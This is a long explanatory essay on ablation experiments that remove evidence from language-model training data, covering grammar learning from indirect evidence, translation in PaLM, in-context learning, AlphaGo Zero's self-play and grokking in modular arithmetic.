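All of these results depend on how well the matching finds the relevant evidence. Nadkarni and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the 20 highest-ranked documents for each question. Depending on the test and the matching method, it judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of them contained enough information to answer the question, and that 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on the same topic. For a question about what herpetologists study, a careers page for aspiring zoologists gave the answer in passing, but a page about the differences between amphibians and reptiles did not. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately with GPT-5's. The proportions are probably smaller among the other 980, lower-ranked documents replaced for each question.

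A model like GPT-5 could do the matching, but running it on the millions of documents in each stretch of training would cost too much. Researchers therefore often use a cheaper search to find candidates, then check those more carefully. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item, then had a language model judge a sample of them. For ZebraLogic, a test made of logic-grid puzzles, they found many exact copies and a few reworded ones. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. These don't give away any answers, but they do show how to solve such puzzles, so whether an ablation should remove them depends on the claim being tested.

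Simple searches also miss relevant examples. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that finds phrases even when some words differ, and lists 36 test items that only this tool flagged as possibly present in a training corpus. One was a question about direct and alternating current, which the corpus answered in different words. An ablation that relied on exact matching would have left that answer in the training data.

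### A removal that took out 30% of a corpus

Removing a common class of examples can remove much of the corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They had first found that models answer trivia questions better when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer. For BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of such documents went from 10 to 10,000. To test whether this was more than a correlation, they trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4 and another on a reduced version of it.

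The researchers matched documents to questions using entity linking, which identifies the people, places and things that a text mentions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The researchers grouped questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted all of their relevant documents. These documents made up about 30% of C4, even though the sample was only a few hundred questions. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about the same on those that had few.

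The retrained model also took 30% fewer training steps because its training set was smaller. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall, and they tried to account for it by examining only the questions whose documents they had removed. But shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too. A general weakening would also have shown up mainly on questions with many documents, because both models did badly on questions with few. Removing the documents probably did cause the large drop on questions with many, given how slight the overall decline was, but a comparison with a model trained without a random 30% of C4 would have made the case much stronger.

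Matching errors add to the uncertainty. In a separate check of the matching method, the researchers read one randomly chosen matched document for each of 300 random trivia questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. Many of the documents deleted for the retraining were therefore probably irrelevant too.

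### Deleting, replacing, editing and masking

Once researchers have found the relevant text, they can handle it in several ways, which differ in what they leave for the model to learn from and in what else they change.

| Method | What the model can still learn from | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete documents | The rest of the corpus | Less data or fewer training steps; a different mix of topics; loss of unrelated text in the same documents |
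| Replace documents | The rest of the corpus and the new documents | A different mix of topics; whatever the new documents teach |
| Edit tokens | The surrounding text and the new wording | Word frequencies; sometimes false or incoherent text |
| Mask the training loss | The surrounding text, with the masked tokens still visible | Fewer tokens to predict |
| Hide tokens behind a placeholder | The surrounding text only | Gaps in the text; fewer tokens to predict |

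Editing appears to be the most precise method, because it changes the fewest tokens. But even small edits can shift the data considerably if they all go in the same direction. Nadkarni and colleagues tested this method on gender bias. They gave two models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and measured how much better the models identified who the pronoun referred to when it fit the stereotype for that person's profession. In the training documents that mentioned the professions, they changed the pronouns that fit the stereotype to the opposite gender, and the bias decreased in both models.

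With the smaller model, one set of swaps changed 0.6% of the tokens and shifted the overall token frequencies by 0.021, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1. In the experiment on facts, replacing 8.5% of the tokens with other documents shifted the frequencies by only 0.017. The swaps also turned each edited document from evidence for the stereotype into evidence against it, so the result combines the effect of losing the old examples with the effect of gaining new ones.

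*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests the hypothesis that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, comes from pairs of phrases in the same training passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers gave a model a small amount of training on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted later ones better. They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models on the result. In-context learning accuracy fell by 51% relative to models that continued on clean text. Corrupting the same number of random tokens reduced it by only 2%.

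The gap between 51% and 2% is strong evidence that these phrases matter, but 51% may overstate how much the models originally relied on them. The GPT-2 models could already learn in context, and Chen and colleagues deliberately used random tokens to make them unlearn this ability. Skipping the original tokens would have left it intact. A random token at the end of a familiar template penalizes the model for following the template. The control had just as much noise, but in places where it did not discourage following a template. A model trained from scratch without the phrases might lose less of this ability.

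Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared removing and rewriting examples more directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four open models and measured how often each one declined to answer unanswerable questions. They chose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples to alter using an influence function, a gradient-based estimate of how a training example changed a model's behavior. They kept the starting model and the order of the data the same for each alteration. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had large effects. The models declined more often when the new answers were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to reply. A large effect from rewriting therefore doesn't show that the model depended on the original examples.

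Marosi and Antal's chess experiments used masking, in which the model reads the masked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This avoids teaching the model anything new and keeps the token count and topic mix the same, but the model can still learn from masked text by using it to predict what comes next. Suppose researchers mask the product in "37 × 48 = 1776" and the next sentence says that dividing 1776 by 37 gives 48. To predict "48", the model has to relate the same three numbers.

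Masked tokens remain visible to the model as context, and some developers use this property on purpose. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, kept toxic text in the training data without training their models to produce it. The models became better at recognizing toxic text and no more likely to write it. *Surprise Masking* (2026) points out that the same property limits privacy, because masking can't formally guarantee that a model has learned nothing from the masked tokens. An ablation that uses masking therefore removes practice at producing something but not exposure to it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also tested a stricter version on medical text, replacing the tokens with a placeholder, which made the context less coherent.

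### Missed evidence and over-removal

Any filter makes two kinds of error, and they bias the conclusion in opposite directions. In a hypothetical corpus, 10,000 documents contain multiplication. A filter removes 9,800 of them but misses 200, and it also removes 10,200 documents that contain no multiplication. If the 200 are enough to teach the skill, the retrained model can multiply, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that it worked out multiplication from general principles. If the 10,200 contained much of the corpus's addition, which multiplication builds on, the model may fail to multiply because it saw too little addition, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that multiplication has to be learned from its own examples.

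A random-removal control doesn't correct either error. It measures the effect of losing 20,000 ordinary documents, but not the effect of keeping the 200 examples the filter missed or of losing the particular 10,200 unrelated documents it removed. Loosening the filter to catch more of the 200 usually removes more unrelated text too.

English language models once seemed surprisingly good at other languages, and unnoticed foreign text in their training data may help explain why. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched six supposedly English corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. This was less than 1% of the text in every corpus, and one corpus had already been through a filter meant to keep only English. RoBERTa's performance in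 a language correlated more strongly with the amount of text in that language than with the language's similarity to English, but the researchers did not retrain the model without the foreign text to test whether it caused the performance. Their detector also mistook some English for other languages. Of 200 lines it flagged as foreign in a corpus of stories, 55 were English, often dialogue.

Even short fragments can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and found that it could handle basic French. A filter that sorts whole documents by language would keep nearly all such quotations. Filters meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model have the same problem. *DETER* (2026) notes that any document the filter misses stays in ordinary training.

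PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training data, between English and 44 other languages. They then trained smaller versions without the pairs. With no examples in its prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model scored an average of 7.4 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, when translating into English from high-resource languages such as French and German. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 points in several conditions.

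Larger models may rely less on direct examples, but they might also make better use of the examples that the search missed. The search could find only closely matching whole sentences, so it would have missed single words paired with their translations. Briakou and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They also read 100 passages that mixed English and French. About 20 contained translations, and about as many contained looser equivalents, such as summaries or paraphrases in the other language.

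Removing too much is harder to notice, because a collapse in performance looks like a clear result. One remedy is to put back text that resembles the removed documents but lacks the direct evidence. In their experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced a document about France and Paris with one that stated the same type of fact about other names, such as a different country and its capital. Accuracy on the target facts fell about as much as it had with unrelated replacements, so the drop came from losing those particular pairs of names rather than text about capitals in general.

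## What language models still learn when the direct examples are gone

Nothing about the word "France" implies that the country's capital is called Paris, so a model that never reads this fact has little to infer it from. A grammar rule, however, applies to thousands of sentences with different words, and it resembles related rules. If researchers remove every sentence that shows the rule directly, a model may still be able to learn it from the remaining text.

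Linguists have argued about a version of this question since the 1960s. Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children hear too few decisive examples of some grammatical rules to learn them from speech alone, so they must be born with some knowledge of language. Researchers can test this by training a model on text without relative clauses, an experiment they couldn't run on a child. If the model still learns the rule, the remaining text contains enough information for at least one learner with no built-in grammar, though this doesn't show how children learn it.

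### Filtering out one construction at a time

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They took about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia and wrote a filter for each of 15 points of grammar. Twelve used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word. The other three searched for particular words, such as "only" followed by "ever". They trained two kinds of new models on each filtered corpus: transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one word at a time).

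Patil and colleagues tested the models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. Accuracy generally fell only modestly when the direct evidence was removed from training. The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, but the two architectures did about equally well on the grammar tests. The researchers concluded that indirect evidence is enough to learn many constructions.

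Some of these removals were narrower than their descriptions suggest. Dai and colleagues, who rebuilt the filters for their own experiments, list the exact conditions. For agreement between words like "this" or "those" and a noun, the filter removed a sentence only if its noun was one of 450 that appear in the tests. "Those products" stayed in the corpus because "products" was not on the list. The filters for passives and for one type of subject-verb agreement also used word lists. Experiments with these filters show that a model can extend a rule to nouns and verbs it has not seen in that construction, which is a weaker result than learning the construction without any examples.

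On other tests, the models did poorly even when trained on the full corpus. When Dai and colleagues rescored the published full-corpus transformers, the models got 33% on "ever" in questions ("Should I ever join?"), 47% on a test of sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", and 53% on pronouns that follow a relative clause. If accuracy on such a test stays the same after the direct examples are removed, the model hasn't preserved an ability, because it lacked that ability even with the examples.

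### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in 5,000 utterances. They removed them all, repeated some of the other text to keep the corpus the same length, and trained small transformers from scratch, with three random seeds for each condition.

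The test used 2,027 phrases of this type that were not in the corpus. A model passed an item if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and those trained without the construction passed 47%.

The paper gives chance performance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. But every comparison involves the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The result of 47% is far above both figures. The direct examples account for 36% of the full models' margin over chance if chance is 6.25%, and 46% if it is 20%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none of the items, so local word statistics can't explain the result.

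Misra and Mahowald also replaced the real phrases with an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus saw over 2,000 examples of the invented order, which fits nothing else in English, and passed 37% of the tests for it. Models that had seen no examples of the real order passed 47% of the tests for the real order, so they learned more about it from the rest of English than the other models learned about the invented order from direct examples. Models also learned some of the construction's finer restrictions without examples. Models trained with and without it both rejected "a blue five pencils", as people do.

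To find out where this knowledge came from, the researchers removed possible sources along with the phrase itself. Removing nearly 16,000 phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look the most similar to it, had almost no effect. Removing about 63,000 utterances that treat a plural measure as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go", made the unseen phrase 36.5% less likely on average. The random-removal control lost roughly nine times as many utterances (about 572,000) and still scored higher. This is strong evidence that the models generalized from measure phrases.

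Adjectives normally appear after "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Another removal made the two equally common in that position, which also lowered the scores considerably. It affected the four-word counting model too, so part of the drop may come from simple word statistics rather than anything like a grammatical rule.

When the corpus still contained "a beautiful five days" and similar phrases, removing the related constructions hurt performance much less. Direct and indirect evidence can therefore partly replace each other, so removing only one understates how much a model can learn from it. Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 direct examples into two halves, one with many different words in the construction and one with fewer, more repetitive ones. Models trained on the varied half usually generalized better.

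### Rules that children rarely hear

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns a small set of classic rules, so results on one rare phrase can't settle it. Yang and colleagues tested four of these rules by training language models on corpora that resemble what a child hears in size and content. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest came from sources such as simple stories. The corpora contained 10, 30 or 50 million words, which roughly covers the range of estimates for what children hear by age five.

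The best-known rule concerns yes/no questions. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A learner who had heard only short sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb and say "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The other tests cover binding (which noun a word like "herself" can refer to), islands (parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of), and when "want to" can be shortened to "wanna". The table shows average accuracy for transformers trained with and without direct evidence and, in the last column, for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

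| Rule | Without, 10M words | With, 10M words | Without, 50M words | With, 50M words | 5-gram, without, 50M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the transformers scored above chance on all four rules without direct evidence, even when trained on only 10 million words. For questions, this only weakly supports their view that the models learned hierarchical structure, because the 5-gram model, which can't represent a long relative clause, did slightly better than the transformer, and the transformer's accuracy didn't improve with five times as much text. Removing the direct evidence made no difference, but the transformer didn't learn the rule when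 that evidence was included.

The binding results are more encouraging, but they combine two tests. Without direct evidence, accuracy on the locality test ("The boy said the girl likes herself") rose from 61% at 10 million words to 80% at 50 million. Matching the pronoun to the nearest noun gives the right answer in that example, so a model might pass without learning the structural rule. On the test of c-command, which depends on where a noun sits in the sentence's structure, accuracy rose only from 45% to 50%, no better than guessing.

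Scores varied even more within the island category. Models trained on 10 million words scored 94% when the island was a clause introduced by a word like "whether", but 37% when it was a relative clause attached to a noun. Yang and colleagues identified direct evidence only for questions and binding, so they had nothing to remove for islands or "wanna". The results for those two rules therefore show what models learn from ordinary text. Differences between the columns for these rules, including gaps of about 13 and 10 points for "wanna", must come from changes in other sentences or from variation between random seeds.

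Children seem to need less text. In earlier studies, their accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers reached only 73% with 100 million words and the direct evidence included. The children's tasks were different, so this comparison is rough. Giving the models built-in preferences, such as extra attention to nearby words or to grammatical structure, improved accuracy on broad grammar tests but had small and inconsistent effects on the four rules. The experiments weaken the claim that some of these rules can't be learned without innate grammar, but they don't explain how children learn so quickly.

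### Which sentences do the teaching

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources of indirect evidence they had thought of. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions to choose which sentences of indirect evidence to remove, taking out 60,000 for each of the 15 points of grammar from Patil and colleagues.

These sentences resembled the tested construction more in structure than in vocabulary. For the 11 points of grammar where a comparison was possible, they met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. Their vocabulary was only 15% to 33% closer to that of the test sentences. For example, the test sentence "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" has a pronoun after a relative clause. One influential sentence for this test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray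 themselves", has the same kind of pronoun but no relative clause. The evidence was also specific to its rule, as removing a rule's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when another rule's evidence was removed.

The size of the loss varied greatly between rules:

| Point of grammar | Direct evidence in the corpus | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after removing indirect evidence |
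|---|---|---|---|
| "This mouse", not "this mice" | 0.47% | 94% | 86% |
| Passive verbs | 4.30% | 87% | 81% |
| "At least" and similar phrases | 7.23% | 73% | 40% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 0.09% | 84% | 42% |
| Pronoun after a relative clause | 0.01% | 62% | 34% |
| "Ever" in questions | 0.01% | 33% | 4% |

Direct evidence made up less than 0.1% of the corpus for four of the 15 points, and all four were among the five with the largest losses. This would be expected if models rely on related sentences when direct examples are scarce. But models also tended to lose more on rules they had learned poorly to begin with, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. An accuracy of 4%, compared with about 50% for guessing, means that the model consistently preferred the wrong sentence, perhaps because "I should ever join" has the word order of a normal statement.

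Direct examples are individually powerful, but there are usually far fewer of them than indirect ones. Direct evidence for phrases like "there aren't many lights" made up only 1.2% of the corpus but 90 of the 100 most influential sentences. Its share fell to 15% among the top 60,000. The retraining experiments don't show that indirect evidence is more powerful per sentence, because they compared indirect sentences chosen for their influence with direct sentences chosen at random.

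### Two abilities that fell sharply

Removing direct examples hurt translation more than it hurt performance on most of the grammar tests. Briakou and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model lost 7.4 BLEU points when trained without translated sentence pairs. Passages containing such pairs made up only 0.34% of PaLM's training data, so having less data overall is unlikely to explain the drop. A control that removes random passages would still be useful for the smaller losses at 8 billion parameters, where variation between random seeds could matter more.

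Part of the loss may come from trouble recognizing the task. The drop was 7.4 points when the prompt contained no examples and 5.9 points when it contained five. Examples in a prompt show the model what to do but contain little of the vocabulary it needs, so they may have made up for some missing practice with the format. The training data contained many translations labeled with a language name and a colon, the same format researchers commonly use in prompts.

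In a separate experiment on the full PaLM model, Briakou and colleagues found that writing the language names in the prompt in their own languages ("Français" instead of "French") raised scores for translation out of English by about 14 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of matching character sequences. Scores rose mainly because the output was more often in the right language. A model trained without translation examples could also answer in the wrong language, even if it had learned many of the words.

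The removal also left much bilingual text in place. About 1.4% of PaLM's training passages mixed English with another language, and roughly three quarters of these contained no detected translation pair. Of 100 English–French passages the researchers read, 10 switched languages in conversation and 21 cited names or titles in the original language. Such passages may help a model connect two languages even though they don't translate whole sentences.

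In-context learning fell even further in relative terms. It dropped by 51% when Chen and colleagues corrupted phrases that shared a template, compared with 2% in their control. The tests included changing a verb's tense and copying a sequence. The effect persisted in models from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, whereas the effect on translation shrank as models got larger.

The drop persisted when the researchers left repeated word sequences intact and altered only the other phrases, so learning to copy repeated sequences could explain only some of it. The two phrases in a pair were also far apart, by 343 tokens on average. These results suggest that models learn to use earlier context from a wide range of patterns. The size of the drop is hard to compare with the results of models trained from scratch, because the random tokens had effects beyond removing evidence.

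### What separates the survivors from the casualties

The experiments on grammar and in-context learning removed different kinds of evidence, so their results differ less than they first appear to. Ordinary web text contains few lists of solved examples like those in a prompt, so Chen and colleagues had little direct evidence to remove, and the phrases they altered were mostly indirect evidence. Their experiment is therefore closer to removing indirect evidence such as "a few days" than to removing direct examples such as "a beautiful five days". When Dai and colleagues removed influential indirect evidence, accuracy on "ever" after "only" also fell by half.

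This suggests that an ability survives when the remaining text contains many examples of the same structure. Phrases built like "a beautiful five days" are common, but there are none built like the invented "five beautiful a days". Translation falls between these cases because word order and sentence structure follow general patterns, but nothing in the rules of French implies that "chien" means "dog". A model can learn some of these word pairs from names, mixed-language passages and the similar contexts in which a word and its translation appear. This probably takes more text or capacity than learning from direct translations, which would fit the smaller loss at 8 billion parameters. Briakou and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

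Related text doesn't always make up for missing direct examples. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, controlled exactly what evidence a model received by using invented words, which appear nowhere else in the corpus. They found only weak generalization. This may be because a model has already learned a lot about how "days" and "miles" behave before they appear in a new construction, but almost nothing about an invented word.

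A model also needs to know the words that express the rule. Yang and colleagues' transformers scored 26% on "wanna" after training on 10 million words of Wikipedia and 78% after training on the filtered child-like corpus. Even in a Wikipedia corpus ten times as large, only 0.011% of sentences contained the word, so the low score is weak evidence about whether encyclopedic English contains evidence for the underlying rule.

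Finally, a minimal-pair test only requires a model to prefer one finished sentence to another, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Translation requires the model to produce every word. A partial loss of knowledge could leave the minimal-pair score unchanged but lower the translation score, so a 7-point drop in BLEU and a 7-point drop in grammatical accuracy don't represent equal losses. None of these studies tested the same ability both ways.

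### Could missed examples explain the results?

Parsers make mistakes, so the supposedly absent construction may still be in the corpus. The filters' output also depends on the software. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt the filter for passives with a newer version of the parser and a small change to the text preparation, it marked 4.30% of the corpus as direct evidence, up from 2.67% in the original study, a difference of about 40,000 sentences. They didn't check by hand how many direct examples remained among their influential sentences, although the filters were designed to remove too much rather than too little.

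Yang and colleagues checked how much direct evidence their filter had missed. For questions, they read 1,000 of about 11,000 sentences that could have contained direct evidence and found none. By a standard rule of thumb, the whole set probably contained no more than about 33. For binding, they found six in 1,000 of 5,700 candidates, which implies about 34 in a corpus of roughly 1.5 million sentences. The filter had removed about 1,000 sentences per corpus of that size, so it missed perhaps 3% of the direct evidence. The true share could be higher, because some of the removed sentences weren't direct evidence.

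Their comparison of the two corpora answers the objection better, because restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate did not clearly improve accuracy on either rule. If about 1,000 direct examples had no clear effect, 34 missed ones are unlikely to explain why the models did as well without the direct evidence. This argument depends on the researchers' definition of direct evidence. Their binding filter removed a sentence only if at least two nouns or pronouns came before the reflexive, so "She hurt herself" stayed in. That sentence doesn't distinguish the correct rule from simpler ones, but it teaches a model that "herself" goes with "she".

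Leakage is a more serious concern for "a beautiful five days", because there the direct examples clearly helped. A final check by hand found that Misra and Mahowald's filter had caught 17 of 18 examples, which suggests that about 140 remained in the corpus. The researchers assumed a more pessimistic 300. To test whether that many examples could teach a word order, they replaced 300 of the real phrases with one of the scrambled orders, and accuracy on that order barely changed.

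The simulation makes leakage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Nothing else in English supported the scrambled orders, while phrases like "a few days" would have supported the 300 real examples. A model might need only a few real examples to apply what it learned from measure phrases here too. Training models with 50, 150 and 300 real examples put back would test this by showing how much of the 23-point gap each amount closes.

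## Measuring how a model solves a problem and how fast it learns

Two models can get the same score by different methods. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 multiplication problems correctly, and both miss 37 × 48, which is 1,776. The first model answers 1,676, the result of forgetting to carry the 1 when adding 296 and 1,480. The second answers 1,739, the correct product of 37 and 47, so it may have recalled the answer to a neighboring problem. If these were twin models, their equal accuracy would suggest that the removal set made no difference, even though it had changed how the model multiplies.

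### Measuring the solution path

Errors are the easiest evidence to collect about how a model solves a problem, but one wrong answer could be a coincidence. A pattern across hundreds of errors, such as answers that are off by a power of ten, is better evidence of the model's method.

Written steps reveal more, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model trained on many textbooks can write out long multiplication because those steps usually follow a multiplication problem, and still compute the final number some other way. Researchers can check this by changing a digit in the written work and seeing whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use that step.

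Researchers examine the computation directly by tracing which parts of the network, together called a circuit, turn the input into the answer. Circuits are easiest to find in small networks that do only one task.

Researchers can also test a model on withheld combinations, which are items whose parts appeared in training but never together. For example, a model might see 5 and 7 in many sums but never in the same sum. It can't answer such an item by recalling a training answer, so success suggests that it learned a rule, or at least that it can fill a gap between similar examples.

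These measures describe a model's method but don't show where it came from. To find the source, researchers still need to compare the model with its twin or search for the training documents that most influenced its answers.

### Measuring speed

Solving speed is how much work a trained model needs to solve one problem, measured in attempts, tokens or search time. Learning speed is how much data or training the model needed to acquire the skill.

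If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is:

P(solved within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one twin has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the other has a 10% chance. With one attempt, their success rates differ by 40 percentage points. With 20 attempts and a way to recognize a correct answer, the first succeeds almost every time and the second 88% of the time, so allowing many attempts hides most of the difference. A model that needs more attempts or more tokens may be guessing until something works, so needing more of them isn't evidence of reasoning.

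To measure learning speed, researchers usually record when a model's score first reaches a set level, such as 99%. They can count in training steps, examples or hours, and the choice of unit can change which model appears to learn faster. They can also measure how quickly a model learns a withheld skill once examples of it are added back to the training data, as Marosi and Antal did in chess.

### AlphaGo Zero

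In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves from a database of 160,000 games, then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's next version left out the human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that it started from completely random play and learned only from games against itself.

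AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations that uses these outputs to look ahead, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After 25,000 games, training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities, π, and the actual results, z. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the loss for each position as:

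loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalizes large parameters. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the program produces steadily better training examples for itself.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and that after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. This result can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the human games, because the programs also differed in other ways. The older one used some hand-designed inputs, separate networks for choosing moves and predicting the winner, and fast simulated games to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero took only the stones on the board as input, and used a single network with a newer design and no simulated games.

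DeepMind also made a closer comparison. It trained a network of similar design on expert games from an online Go server, and paired it with the same search method. *Neural Networks for Chess* reports three differences:

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Higher at first; leveled off at about 3,500 Elo after 40 hours | Higher after about 20 hours; rose above 4,000 Elo |
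| Predicting the winner of professional games | Better at first | Better after about 15 hours |
| Predicting the expert's next move | Better throughout | Worse throughout |

Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games and a 500-point lead about 95%. The self-play network was better at winning and at predicting the winner but worse at predicting human moves, so it had learned a different style. Some of that difference was inevitable, because only the other network had been trained to imitate humans. An unfamiliar move also doesn't prove that the program found it by reasoning, since self-play reinforces whatever tends to win.

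Even this comparison changed more than the source of the games. One network learned from a fixed collection, while the other received a growing supply of new games, with moves chosen by a search that played better than the network alone. The result shows that human games were unnecessary for reaching this level. To test whether human games help or hurt, researchers would have to train one network on them first, start an identical network without them, and then give both the same self-play training.

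Training without human games did not remove all human knowledge from the program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that the program is a hybrid that also benefited from its designers' knowledge. The designers gave it the rules and a search method, and they added rotated and mirrored copies of each position to its training data because these are equivalent in Go. A later program, AlphaZero, did not use these copies and played slightly better, so they were not essential.

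AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that Go players learn, without seeing a human game. After 10 hours of training, it preferred a weak corner move. By 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence common in professional play, and it later came to prefer a new variation. Someone who examined only the 47-hour version might have concluded that it had copied the sequence from professionals. Solving a problem the way humans do is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on human examples.

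The program learned skills in a less humanlike order. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, much as beginners do. But it learned ladders late, while human players learn them early. A ladder is a long diagonal chase, and following one requires looking 30 or more moves ahead. Facebook AI (2019) found that its program of this type, ELF OpenGo, never fully mastered ladders.

How quickly AlphaGo Zero learned depends on whether we count hours or games. It needed 36 hours to pass a program that had trained for several months. But it played 4.9 million games over three days, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. At a steady rate, it would have played about 1.4 million games before overtaking the network trained on human games, far more than the 160,000 in the original AlphaGo's database. A network probably learned much more from a human game than from an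 early self-play game, but the computer could produce self-play games very fast.

AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialized chips in match play, while its predecessor used 48. This common comparison measures the hardware used to play, not how fast either system learned. Training AlphaGo Zero took 64 graphics processors for the network updates alone. Search also greatly improves playing strength. The largest version of AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo with search, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice.

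### How many examples it takes to learn a rule

In modular arithmetic, researchers can easily say exactly what share of the problems a network has seen. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 gives 2 because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 97, there are only 97 numbers, so researchers can write out every equation and choose which ones to withhold. It is hard to say what share of Go a network has seen, because nobody can list every position.

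Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on half of the division equations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. The model got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and reached nearly perfect accuracy only close to step 1,000,000. The researchers named this delayed generalization grokking. If they had stopped at step 50,000, they would have concluded that the model could only memorize.

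The delay depends on the training settings. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a run on the same task with weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. That model also fit its training equations in under 1,000 steps, but it generalized after about 79,000.

How fast a model learns also depends on how many equations it sees. Power and colleagues tested a task in which the model combines two rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, five such removals would make learning take five to eight times as long. The models still fit the training equations within about 1,000 to 10,000 steps and eventually reached perfect accuracy. Because the removals were random, the delay is the kind of general effect that a random-removal control measures.

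No training fraction was large enough for every task. With the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the models failed to generalize within 100,000 steps even when they trained on 95% of the equations. They might or might not have generalized with more steps.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation of why the number of examples matters. With weight decay, training minimizes a combination of prediction error and parameter size:

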